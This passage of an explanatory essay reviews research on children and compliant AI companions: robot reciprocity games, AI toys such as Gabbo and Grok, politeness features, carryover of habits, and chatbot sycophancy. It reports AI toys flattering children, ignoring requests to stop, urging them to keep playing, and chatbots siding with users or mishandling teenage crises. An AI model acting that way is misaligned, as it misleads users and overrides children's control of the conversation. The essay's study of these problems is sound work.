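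The researchers tested children aged 8 to 10 at one European school and analysed the choices of 116 of them. Each player started a game with three LEGO bricks and chose whether to contribute or keep them. If both players contributed, each ended up with five. A player who contributed alone lost all three, while a player who kept them always ended up with three. The child first watched the robot play with a schoolmate, whom the researchers had told to contribute. The robot, which a researcher controlled from outside the room, either joined in or announced that it would not play. The child then played with the robot.

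Of the children who had seen the robot join in, 81% put their bricks in, compared with 36% of those who had seen it refuse. The children remembered how the robot had treated someone else and acted on it.

The children could have made these choices without thinking they owed the robot anything. If a child believes the robot will put its bricks in with probability *p*, she can expect 5*p* bricks if she puts hers in and 3 if she keeps them, so putting them in is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.6. A sensible child would think *p* was higher after the robot had cooperated than after it had refused, so she could make the same choices even if she saw it as a slightly unreliable vending machine. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that trust plays a part in this game and propose other games to separate it from reciprocity.

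The game also couldn't show whether children take advantage of an obliging partner, because they have nothing to gain by it. A child who keeps her bricks while the robot puts its own in gets three instead of five. In Mia's coin game, by contrast, she earned most by keeping her coins while her partner shared. An experiment in which children gain by being selfish and the robot keeps sharing anyway would be more informative about always-compliant companions.

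A little over a third of the children trusted the robot even after seeing it refuse. The novelty of playing with a robot may have been worth the risk to them, and the bricks were going towards a shared tower anyway. Each child played only once, so the results can't show whether these children would still trust the robot after a second refusal.

### Does owning a robot lower a child's regard for it?

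Children evidently see no conflict between owning something and having to treat it decently. In Shen's experiment, very few children thought it wrong to own Momo or to own a cat or dog, yet every child who met the robot said that hitting a pet was wrong. Children's willingness to let someone sell Robovie is therefore weak evidence that they had little respect for it.

They also seem to think it matters who the owner is. Kahn and colleagues asked the children to imagine that aliens had come to an Earth with no people on it, only robots like Robovie. 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell the robots, although only 11% had said a person couldn't sell Robovie. And 72% said it would be wrong for an alien to make Robovie its personal maid and worker.

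So most of the children didn't think that just anyone may own a robot. They may have thought that people have a special claim on the machines they build, or they may just have disliked the aliens, who had already shut a robot in a warehouse for two years. The maid question comes closest to the worry about masters and servants, but Kahn and colleagues didn't ask whether a child may use Robovie in the same way.

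There is firmer evidence that it matters whether a robot seems to control its own movement. *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior* (Chernyak and Gary, 2014) compared a robot dog that seemed to move by itself with one that seemed to be under remote control. The dog's autonomy predicted children's moral concern for it and how kindly they behaved. In a fuller version published in 2016, 5- and 7-year-olds credited the autonomous robot with more feelings, and children with a dog at home were more likely to treat the robot kindly.

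A second experiment found a similar effect on what children believe. In *Children’s psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, a robot called Robbie knocked down a block tower that another child had supposedly built. Children were less likely to attribute psychological qualities to Robbie when an adult seemed to be steering it with a device on a cable than when it seemed to act alone. That made them less likely to think it had knocked the tower down on purpose, and so less likely to blame it. The experiment was about wrongs that a robot commits, but a child who thinks someone else is controlling a robot also has little reason to feel sorry for it.

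A child who orders a robot about will not necessarily think less of it, because obedience is different from remote control. A remote-controlled dog has no say in what it does, whereas a talking bear that tells the story a child asks for seems to have listened, understood and agreed. The bear could therefore seem quite autonomous while doing everything she wants. Consistent with this, most of the younger children thought Momo had feelings even though they had been reading commands to it from a sheet.

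Owning a robot is different from controlling it, and a robot that acts on its own can still be owned. A family can own a robot that wanders about as it likes, and a child can steer a robot that belongs to her school. None of these experiments compared children who were given a robot to keep with children who were told the same robot was only visiting, so they don't show whether owning a robot lowers a child's regard for it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by setting up that comparison, having an adult cut short the robot's turn in a game, and seeing which children objected.

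## How compliant are the AI companions that children use now?

Researchers scripted Robovie's protest about losing its turn, but a company that sells talking toys has less reason to write such a line. Startups are putting chatbots into dolls, action figures and robots for children, according to NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026), but few researchers have watched children use them. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) observed children aged 6 to 11 at the University of Washington. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study of younger children in London. In both studies, the toys sounded friendly but often failed to do what the children wanted.

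### From a child's voice to a toy's reply

An AI toy typically handles a child's remark in several steps. One program detects when the child has finished speaking, and another turns the recording into text. The toy sends this text to a language model along with the conversation so far, any saved notes about the child, and a character prompt (hidden instructions that describe the toy's persona). The model writes a reply, a filter may check it for unsuitable content, and a speech program reads it aloud.

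The character prompt sets a companion's tone. Curio sells three plush toys with the same core software but different personalities. It markets Grok (not xAI's chatbot) as a fearless rocket, Grem as a wise and warm-hearted companion, and Gabbo as a robot that sparks creativity. A prompt for such a character might tell the model to be cheerful, keep its answers short and suggest a game when the conversation stalls. A model playing a cheerful friend will seldom disagree, even if the prompt doesn't forbid it.

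Problems at the other steps can keep the same toy from doing what a child asks. If the speech program mishears her, the model answers something she didn't say. If the microphone is off while the toy talks, she can't interrupt it. If only one exact phrase shuts the toy down, other ways of asking won't work.

### How training rewards agreement

Developers can make a language model agreeable without intending to. A newly built model only continues text, so developers train it further on human preferences. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each reply. The developers then adjust the language model to write higher-scoring replies.

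Take the girl whose friend didn't save her a seat. Reply A tells her that she deserves better friends, and reply B suggests that her friend may not have seen her come in. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. Reward models usually assume that this percentage depends on the difference between the two scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

A preference of 60% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

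Developers don't simply maximise the score, because the model might then produce strange text that happens to score well. They usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for straying from the original model, and a number β sets how heavy the penalty is. The best solution multiplies the original odds of giving A instead of B by e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β), which in this case equals 1.5^(1/β). If the original model gave the two replies equally often, the trained model would give the agreeable one this often:

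| β (weight of the penalty) | Share of agreeable replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a light penalty, the model almost always does what raters only mildly prefer. The 60% figure is invented, and the same arithmetic works in the other direction, so raters who slightly preferred the frank reply would produce a frank model. Developers can also tell raters to mark down flattery. But raters are usually adults who judge one conversation at a time, so their choices don't measure how a year of such replies affects a six-year-old.

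The same training encourages obedience, since raters tend to prefer replies that carry out the request. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, mostly dangerous or unsuitable ones. These refusals don't protect any interest of the model's own, so a child has nothing to offer in exchange for a yes and gets little practice in negotiation.

A toy built on another company's model also has these tendencies. Sim reports in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns* that the toy Gabbo contains a voice-activated chatbot developed by OpenAI.

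### Why a toy might flatter a child and still not stop

Companies that want children to keep using a product have another reason to avoid refusals, because a child may put down a toy that refuses to play. Dangol and colleagues note that praise, on the other hand, may keep the child engaged. This fits Kahn's prediction that companies would choose whichever design made the most money.

But the same incentive discourages obedience when a child wants to stop. A toy that falls silent as soon as she asks will have shorter conversations than one that suggests another game. Dangol and colleagues summarise independent tests in which some AI toys encouraged children to carry on instead of letting them take control, and safeguards weakened during long conversations. They also cite surveys by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, in which many parents were open to AI toys for learning but wary of ones that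 act as companions or make it hard to stop.

The tests and surveys don't show what toy companies intend. A toy that keeps talking after a child says "go to bed" may just have a badly designed off switch.

### Eight children and three toys

The children in the Washington study belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group that regularly helps researchers design technology. In two sessions in October 2025, they played freely with Grok, Grem or Gabbo, mostly in pairs or threes, and completed comic strips about things that might go wrong with an AI toy. The researchers analysed about 262 minutes of video, the comics and the toys' conversation logs.

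At first the children asked the toys the kinds of questions they might ask a new classmate, about names, birthdays and favourite colours. Three children squealed when a toy said its favourite number was seven.

The children had more trouble when they wanted a toy to stop. The adults had told them to say "go to sleep", but the children kept using other words. Elias (all the names are pseudonyms) told his toy "Go to bed" and then asked it to go to bed "for like two seconds". It kept suggesting things to do until an adult helped. Elias complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

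The children became blunter as their requests failed. Joon politely asked for a different song when Gabbo played one he didn't want, then said "stop" several times, and then tried "go to sleep". Three children in another group repeated "go to sleep" more and more loudly while shaking and banging their toy. Elias and his partner Owen told Grok, "Stop. You're arrested." When that failed too, they gave up interrupting and asked for a joke, one of the things it kept offering. It told them one about a rocket school, and they briefly had fun together.

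The toys stayed friendly when children insulted them, and often apologised. Children called them "ugly" and "dumb" and joked about throwing one in the ocean. When Elias said he was smarter than the toy, it told him he was really smart. When Joon said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, the toy misheard this as something about "killing rocks" and kept offering facts and suggestions for play.

The toys refused only a few of the children's requests. In one case, a child asked a toy to "get mad", and it stayed agreeable, replying that it was there to chat and have fun.

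Dangol and colleagues argue that the children's behaviour got worse because the toys never reacted to it. This is plausible, but the toys were also failing to listen, which would annoy most people. In one comic, Joon put Grok in water as a punishment, saying it "did not work" and "did not listen". The researchers had no toy that objected to insults or reliably stopped when told, so they couldn't separate these explanations. The children were also playing in groups, so one child's rude jokes may have encouraged others to join in.

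If Joon's reasons are typical, the children were angry because the toys disobeyed them. Their situation differs from that of the boy in Kahn's thought experiment, whose robot does everything he asks. Their behaviour may still be consistent with the worry about masters and servants, since a master feels entitled to punish a servant for not listening. With only eight children, who already knew the adults in the room, we can't tell how common such behaviour is or whether it continues after the first few hours with a toy.

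### An imaginary present

The Cambridge researchers, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, video-recorded 14 younger children, aged 3 to 5, playing with Gabbo at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. Several children became visibly frustrated when Gabbo seemed not to be listening, and it sometimes did not respond when they tried to interrupt.

Gabbo was also bad at pretending. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Another three-year-old might well have pretended to open it. In pretend play each child has to accept some of the other's ideas, and when the ideas clash, they have to work out whose version to play. Gabbo didn't go along with the child's idea or suggest another version of the game.

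Gabbo also responded poorly to feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, told the child not to worry because it was a "happy little bot", and asked what to talk about next. The University of Cambridge notes that this may have suggested to the child that the sadness was unimportant. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", it reminded her to follow the guidelines. The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) reports that the conversation had been fluent until then and that the girl had given the toy a couple of kisses. The reply sounds like a safety rule meant for adult users, though the researchers don't say what caused it.

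It would have been better to play along with the pretend present and to reply warmly to "I love you". A companion can therefore be too compliant in one situation and not compliant enough in another. A friend might play along with a pretend present but object when somebody takes the last biscuit.

Gabbo had particular trouble when more than two people were playing, and it sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. This matters for negotiation because a toy that can't tell two children apart can't keep track of whose turn it is. One that kept track might help siblings by reminding them whose turn was next.

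AI can disrupt a group of older children in a different way, even when it works properly. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. In some classroom studies, children went quiet when their peers used AI answers to dismiss them, and began asking the AI questions instead of asking each other. Students who worked with an AI "peer" said it gave answers instead of collaborating. If the class treats an AI's answer as final, children no longer need to give each other the reasons that Piaget considered so valuable.

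The Cambridge study was deliberately small. It examined one toy, didn't compare it with a doll or a human playmate, and didn't test what children learn about sharing or settling disputes. Its main conclusions are about safety standards. Some of the nursery staff and other early-years workers who took part thought such toys could eventually help with language.

### Friendly without being obedient

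These toys don't fit the description of an always-compliant companion very well. They almost always sound agreeable, but they don't reliably do what a child says. They also can't be negotiated with the way another child can. If Joon's brother kept singing a song that Joon hated, Joon could offer to let him choose the next game. His brother might still say no, but he would have some reason for it, and Joon could try a better offer. Gabbo kept playing its song because it hadn't registered the request, so no offer would have helped. A child can learn from this which words the toy responds to, but that is different from learning to persuade somebody.

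On Selman's scale, Elias and Owen used only unilateral strategies with Grok. They gave it orders, and when those failed, they accepted what it offered. That may have been sensible with this toy.

A frustrating toy may do less harm than an obliging one, because children are less likely to prefer it to a friend. Jason Yip, who directs KidsTeam, says in UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that we don't know how long children will want to play with these toys. But companies have good reason to fix the faults, so on present evidence AI toys are likely to become more compliant. A toy that hears better and stops when told would be more obedient, and unless its makers changed other things too, it would still flatter children as much and need nothing from them.

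### Toys, chatbots and voice assistants compared

Companion chatbots and voice assistants comply differently from toys. The table compares all three on the four features of compliance. The toy entries come mostly from Curio's products, and some of the other entries are inferences from how the products work.

| | AI toys | Companion chatbots | Voice assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Unreliable, especially when a child says stop | Probably high for ordinary typed requests | Better than the toys, but they often mishear |
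| Agreement | High, even in reply to insults | High, by users' accounts | Limited, since most exchanges are commands or questions |
| No claims of its own | Yes, apart from urging the child to play on or use an app | Yes, though a character can pretend to have needs | Yes |
| Ownership | The family buys the toy | The family can delete the app, but the company controls the character | The family buys the speaker |

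Joon and his partner Malik said that Alexa interrupted less and responded faster than their toy. Joon thought an Alexa inside a stuffed animal would be "fine", which suggests that his complaint was mainly about the software. Two boys' opinions are weak evidence, though, and Dangol and colleagues cite earlier research in which voice assistants often misheard children or failed to carry out their requests. Children then repeated themselves, spoke louder or reworded the request, and parents often stepped in. Companies are now adding language models to voice assistants, which could make them better at following requests and also more likely to flatter.

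A teenager who types to a companion chatbot avoids most of these hearing problems and can end the conversation at any moment. The more obvious issue is that the chatbot agrees with its user. CBS News quotes one teenager as saying that when you talk to AI, "you are always right". It also reports that a friend of his had a chatbot write the text message that ended a two-year relationship. In that case the problem was the chatbot's obedience, which spared the boy from finding his own words for a difficult conversation. Researchers have measured, mostly with adults, how often chatbots side with their users in a quarrel.

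Other product tests have measured safety. Saha and colleagues cite an evaluation in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises, such as suicidal thoughts, and directed the user to relevant support in only 10%. A chatbot could fail such a test by agreeing with the teenager, misunderstanding or changing the subject, so the result doesn't measure how compliant these chatbots are.

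None of these products needs anything from a child, but some make demands that serve the company. When Elias and Owen asked for music, their toy told them to use its app. Joon and Malik, in another group, said their toy was "advertising" when it sent them to the app. One of the study's comic strips showed a fictional toy that forgot a child's friends and asked for a paid subscription to improve its memory. A girl called Sofia conceded that the toy had a "good point" but questioned whether she really needed to pay $4.99 a month. She started haggling as soon as the toy asked for something, although with a real product she would be bargaining with a business. Another girl, Ivy, was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, apparently because she wanted it to call her, so at least some children might welcome a companion that contacts them first.

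Ownership is clearest with toys. Gabbo costs £80, and the Washington children imagined throwing theirs away and showed no sign of thinking it belonged to itself. A chatbot is more like a service, since the company that runs it can change its personality or withdraw it. A child can lose a chatbot "friend" without doing anything wrong or having a chance to make up.

### Who uses them

Good figures on use exist for chatbots but are scarce for toys. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, published in October. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, and about a quarter used AI at least weekly, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which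 surveyed 1,204 children in March, found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used chatbots. The October figure may be lower because that survey focused on free time, which would leave out some use for school.

Surveys of AI companionship cover teenagers and young adults, not younger children. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* describes a 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. In 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

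| Age | What the survey counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Has used a chatbot or companion | 36% | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 11 | Same | 55% | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 13 | Same | 73% | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 9–12 | Has used a chatbot | 58% | Common Sense Media |
| 13–15 | Same | 71% | Common Sense Media |
| 16–17 | Same | 77% | Common Sense Media |
| 13–17 | Has tried an AI companion | 72% | CSBA |
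| 15–22 | Has used AI as a companion | 33% | Gault |

The last two rows differ by more than a factor of two. The surveys covered different ages and countries, and one asked about ever trying a companion product while the other asked about using AI for company. Estimates of how many teenagers have an AI friend can vary widely depending on the question.

Most young people don't seem to be giving up their friends for AI. Most of the teenagers in the 2025 survey who used AI companions spent more time with real-life friends than with the companions, and Gallup found that about 93% of its respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI, and 11% of the teenagers, said in the October survey that they enjoyed it "a lot". These low figures are evidence against the idea that children find AI an irresistible playmate, though they may simply reflect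 how many of them use it as a tool.

A smaller group of children could be relying on AI more than the averages suggest. In the March survey, 40% of the children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. Among users who found it harder to make friends, 48% had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who didn't find it hard at all. Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend. Lonely people may turn to AI, or AI may make them lonelier, and Gallup says it can't tell which from its data.

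Neither the October survey nor Gallup's covered children under nine, the age group of everyone in the Cambridge study and five of the eight children in Washington. The surveys also didn't measure how the AI behaved, such as whether it took the user's side in a quarrel or stopped when asked, or test how well the young people shared or negotiated. In the October survey, 9- to 12-year-olds who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it, but the published figures don't show whether they would otherwise have spent that hour with a friend, on homework or on YouTube.

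## Do children carry habits learned with machines over to people?

Some children in the Washington study ended up shouting at a toy that wouldn't stop talking. That matters much more if it changes how they speak to their brothers and sisters at home, which people who worry about carryover think it might. The most direct test of carryover with children so far used a nonsense word.

### Teaching children to say "bungo"

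In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 22 children aged 5 to 10 chatted with two cartoon characters on a tablet, a robot and a cactus. A hidden operator supplied the characters' words. The first character told the child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. A few minutes later, it slowed to less than a quarter of its usual speed until the child said the word. Fourteen children said it the first time this happened, and the others needed one to three reminders.

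The children then talked to the second character, a parent and a researcher, in that order. Each partner slowed down at some point without mentioning the word. Parents did this again at home, mostly within a day.

| Partner who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |
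| Researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |

Hiniker and colleagues invented the word "bungo", which was in effect an order that the machine always obeyed. The children could only have learned it from the character, so the study could show that the word had carried over without a control group. A few minutes with the machine changed what most of the children said to a parent.

The children used the word differently with different partners, though. They said it to the second character matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully. One boy, whose mother had slowed down twice, began to speak slowly too. When she said "bungo", he gave the machine's scripted reply, thanking her for the reminder. Some children objected. One girl told her mother she was turning into the robots, then looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?"

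Most of the children waited while the researcher asked questions very slowly, and some grinned or glanced at their parent. Eleven children used the word with their parent but not with the researcher, and at most two did the reverse. If children were equally likely to say it to either adult, a split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

The children seem to have treated "bungo" as a word for machines that was fun to try on a parent. By the same logic, the boy in Kahn's thought experiment might jokingly order his father to fetch water and still ask a neighbour politely.

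Hiniker told the University of Washington that parents shouldn't worry, but that talking to such agents might still subtly influence children's language or tone with other people. This study couldn't have detected that influence. The children knew exactly where they had got "bungo" because it is such an odd word, but a bossy tone is ordinary enough that a child could slip into one without noticing. Researchers would need a control group to detect that kind of carryover, because children boss people about anyway.

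The researcher was also an adult stranger conducting an interview, and many children are on their best behaviour with such a person whatever they were doing beforehand. Nobody tested whether the children would say "bungo" to a sibling or classmate, with whom they have less reason to be polite. The study covered only a day or so after a single session, so it can't show what months of giving orders would do.

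### Orders and impatience at home

Adults worried about children's manners towards voice assistants before anyone had tested whether those worries were justified. The Independent's *Amazon’s Alexa to reward children who behave politely* quotes Simon Leggett, research director at Childwise, who asked whether children who get used to telling an assistant "do this, do that" would speak the same way to shop assistants or teachers. Eight years later, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) still describes concerns about children's verbal aggression towards smart speakers as anecdotal. It also found that parents' responses to such aggression depend partly on how humanlike and alive the device seems to them, so some parents probably talk to their children about it more than others do.

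The reassuring evidence comes from adults. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. According to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), they found little reason to worry that assistants were making adults ruder to each other. But adults learned their manners long before they owned a smart speaker, so we can infer little from this finding about a five-year-old who is still learning hers.

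People seem to become less polite to a machine that doesn't require politeness. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,684 participants in which politeness towards an AI declined over a session. This supports the idea that people form habits with a machine, but it doesn't show that anyone became less polite to other people as a result.

Children may treat machines and people differently because they rank machines below people. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) describes a study by Festerling and Siraj of 27 children aged 6 to 10 in Germany. It suggested that children may see voice assistants as morally inferior to humans. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, children thought an unequal split was fairer when a robot got the smaller share than when a child did, and this difference grew with age. A child who thinks a machine deserves less has a reason to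 use different manners with it. If this keeps habits from carrying over, carryover should be most likely in the youngest children, although none of these studies tested that.

Impatience is a related worry. In *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022) discuss the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that moral skills need practice. They suggest that children will look to robots for instant gratification when friendship with people takes patience, and consider whether children will get used to being cruel because robots don't normally object. These arguments are philosophical, and Constantinescu and colleagues also conclude that well-designed robots could help children develop virtues. The only relevant observation comes from Hiniker's study, where children who had just learned to hurry a machine along with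 one word mostly waited for the researcher to finish.

Studies that follow children for months or years would be far more informative. Constantinescu and colleagues noted in 2022 that such studies of robots and children's social development were lacking, partly because the robots were expensive and not built for years of daily use. Smart speakers don't have these limitations, and families have owned them for more than a decade. *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020) examines their long-term use in homes and notes that most earlier research observed children during short laboratory sessions. But no study seems to have recorded how children spoke to their siblings or friends before a speaker arrived and again some months later.

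### Rewarding children for saying "please"

Technology companies responded to parents' worries before researchers had established whether there was a problem. In April 2018 Amazon announced Magic Word, a feature that gives children positive reinforcement when they say "please" to Alexa (Amazon, 2018). Google followed that November with Pretty Please. *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays* (Rincon, 2018) explains that a user who politely asks for a five-minute timer will often hear "Thanks for asking so nicely" before it starts. As the companies described them, both features reward politeness but don't require it, so the assistant still complies when a child makes a rude request.

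Neither company's announcement offers evidence that its feature changes how children talk to people, and no independent test with children seems to exist. Some psychologists doubted the features were needed. The University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) reports that many thought politeness to virtual assistants mattered less than parents believed and might even be a distraction.

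The closest experiments tested adults and suggest that "please" can backfire. In *Fresh Start* (Wen, Hanson and colleagues, 2023), 69 adults, mostly students at an engineering university, handled ten food orders. For each, they told a robot called Pepper to have the kitchen prepare the dish, then asked one of two people to deliver it. Each participant had to begin every instruction to the robot with one of three phrases. The researchers counted indirect requests such as "Could you prepare a cheeseburger?", which English speakers often use to be polite.

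| Required phrase | Indirect requests to the robot | Requests to people that included "please" |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
| "Excuse me Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
| "Pepper please" | 27% | 46% |

"Pepper please" leads naturally into a command ("Pepper please prepare a cheeseburger"), so people who had to say it phrased their requests more bluntly. Wen, Barton and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in an earlier experiment with 90 people. It may not apply to Magic Word and Pretty Please, which let a child put "please" anywhere in the sentence, as in "Could you please play my song?"

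Participants did not carry this bluntness over to the human delivery drivers. They made indirect requests to the drivers 74% to 86% of the time, whichever phrase they had to use with the robot, Pepper. The word "please" may have carried over, since people who had to say it to Pepper said it to the drivers about three times as often as those who had to say "Hey". But the evidence for an effect across all three groups was inconclusive, and the task took only five to seven minutes.

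As with "bungo", children seem to have carried over a single word more easily than a way of treating people. This is mildly encouraging for those worried about bossiness, but it also suggests that a politeness feature could get children to say "please" more often without making them more considerate.

In the earlier experiment, however, which took place online by text chat, the way participants phrased their requests to the robot did carry over to partners they had been told were human. Wen and colleagues suggest that participants may not have believed these partners were people, or that being face to face makes everyone politer. Either explanation could matter for teenagers, who often type to a chatbot and to their friends on the same phone. Carryover might be more likely between a chatbot and texted friends than between a talking bear and a classmate, but nobody has tested that with teenagers.

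Assistants could also correct rude users instead of rewarding polite ones. *No Universal Courtesy* describes research by Bonfert and colleagues in which a voice assistant's gracious corrections made users more polite, though those who felt judged resisted.

### Do children copy what robots do?

A companion could also influence children by example. Peter, Kühne and Barco (2021), in *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?*, had 61 children aged 8 to 10 take turns with a robot to play a game against a computer. After each of four rounds, the player could give away some stickers. Children who saw the robot give generously gave away more stickers than those who saw it give little, and the difference was clearest in the last round.

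The generous robot also made children think more of their peers are generous. Of the results on robots and sharing, this comes closest to showing an effect on how children treat people, because a child who thinks everyone shares may feel she ought to. But the children made their choices while still playing with the robot, and the experiment didn't test whether they were more generous with classmates the next day.

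A robot can sometimes affect how much children share just by watching them. *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior* (Li, Liu and Pang, 2025) compared how many stickers young children shared when a person, a robot or nobody was watching. The 3-year-olds shared an average of 3.1 stickers in front of a person, 3.6 in front of a robot and 1.6 when alone. The 5-year-olds shared 3.9, 3.1 and 3.3 in the same conditions, so the robot seemed to make little difference to them. If the younger children shared more because something was watching, they may well stop doing so when it leaves.

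Robots can also lead children into mistakes. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) adapted Solomon Asch's experiment, in which a person says which of three lines matches another after hearing several people give the same wrong answer. Forty-three British children aged 7 to 9 answered either alone or after three small humanoid robots. The robots were wrong on 12 of the 18 trials. On those trials, the children with robots made more mistakes than those tested alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. In a separate experiment, adults went along with a group of people but not with the robots.

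Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the robots because an adult had included the robots in the test, which made them seem like authorities on the answers. The study had no condition in which other children gave the wrong answers, so it can't show whether robots influence children as much as peers do. The researchers also did not test whether going along with robots made children more likely to go along with people later.

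When children can copy either a robot or a person, the robot may have less influence. In *Who will you imitate?*, Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025) tested 18 groups of four children and teenagers in an imitation game led by a robot. When the robot made odd gestures, they tended to ignore it and copy someone else in the group. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, the way a robot built rapport affected how much young children reused its words in their own stories.

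We can learn little about obedience from these experiments, because the robots were giving things away, offering opinions or leading a game. The sticker results do fit better with the idea that children copy a companion than with the idea that they learn to act as its master. But children may not see a companion that wants nothing as generous, because it has nothing to give up, whereas the generous robot gave away stickers it could have kept.

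### The comparison with violent games

Kahn's analogy with violent television and games works only if these make children more aggressive, and the evidence for that now looks fairly weak, at least for games. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games more often later became slightly more physically aggressive, even after the researchers accounted for how aggressive they had been at the start. When the researchers also accounted for other characteristics, a child whose violent game play was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.08 standard deviations higher on later aggression.

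Even that may be too high. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein's 2019 study of about 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds found no link between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour as reported by the teenagers' carers. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, which stopped them from trying several analyses and reporting only the most striking result. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't rule out a small effect that builds up over years, but it would probably have detected a large one.

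The best-known evidence on television is a 2003 study by Rowell Huesmann and colleagues, in which children who watched more violence were more aggressive as adults about 15 years later. But parents who let a six-year-old watch violent programmes may differ from other parents in many ways that could also affect aggression.

Carryover from robots could be larger than this, because asking a robot to play cards is very like asking a friend, whereas nothing a child does at school is much like firing a gun in a game. But that argument relies on robots being different from games, so anyone who makes it can no longer use games as an analogy for robots. Only studies of children with robots can settle whether children carry habits over from robots to people.

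### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would randomly give some families an obedient companion and others none, then observe the children with other children after several months. It would need a third group whose companion took up as much time but didn't always do as it was told. Otherwise, if the children with obedient companions became worse at negotiating, nobody could tell whether they had learned to give orders or had spent less time with friends.

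The researchers could film each child with an unfamiliar child of the same age and one toy that both want. They would count orders and offers, time how long the child waits before interrupting, and record what she does when the other child says no. The people scoring the films shouldn't know which children had an AI companion. Parents' reports would be much less convincing because parents know whether their child had one. The children in Hiniker's study behaved very differently with a parent and a stranger, so the researchers should also film each child with a sibling or a friend.

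Researchers should compare the beginning of each session with the end. A boy who starts by giving orders but soon begins to bargain has carried a habit over but is already losing it. It would be more worrying if he were still giving orders after an hour, or if the other child had given in.

The researchers would also have to count how often children give way. If some children learned to give more orders while others copied the companion and became more obliging, the average number of orders might not change.

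Such a test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

children in each group. For a difference of half a standard deviation, that is 63 children per group. For a tenth of a standard deviation, about the size of the gaps between only children and others, it is nearly 1,600. Hiniker's 22 children, split into two groups, would reliably have shown only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be enormous. Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, collected data from 147 children aged 5 to 12, and even a sample of that size, divided in two, would be likely to miss anything much smaller than half a standard deviation.

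A small experiment that finds no carryover is therefore only weak reassurance. Researchers who can't recruit thousands of families could study children who have few playmates, or whose playmates usually give in, since any carryover should be easiest to detect in these children.

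## Does an agreeable AI make people less willing to repair a quarrel?

It is easier to test the effect of a chatbot's bad advice than to test whether habits formed with a chatbot carry over to people, and researchers have already tested the effect of bad advice with thousands of adults. They gave participants a chatbot that took their side in a conflict, then asked how willing they were to make up with the other person.

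### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done. They gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. Another language model then classified each reply as approving, disapproving or neither.

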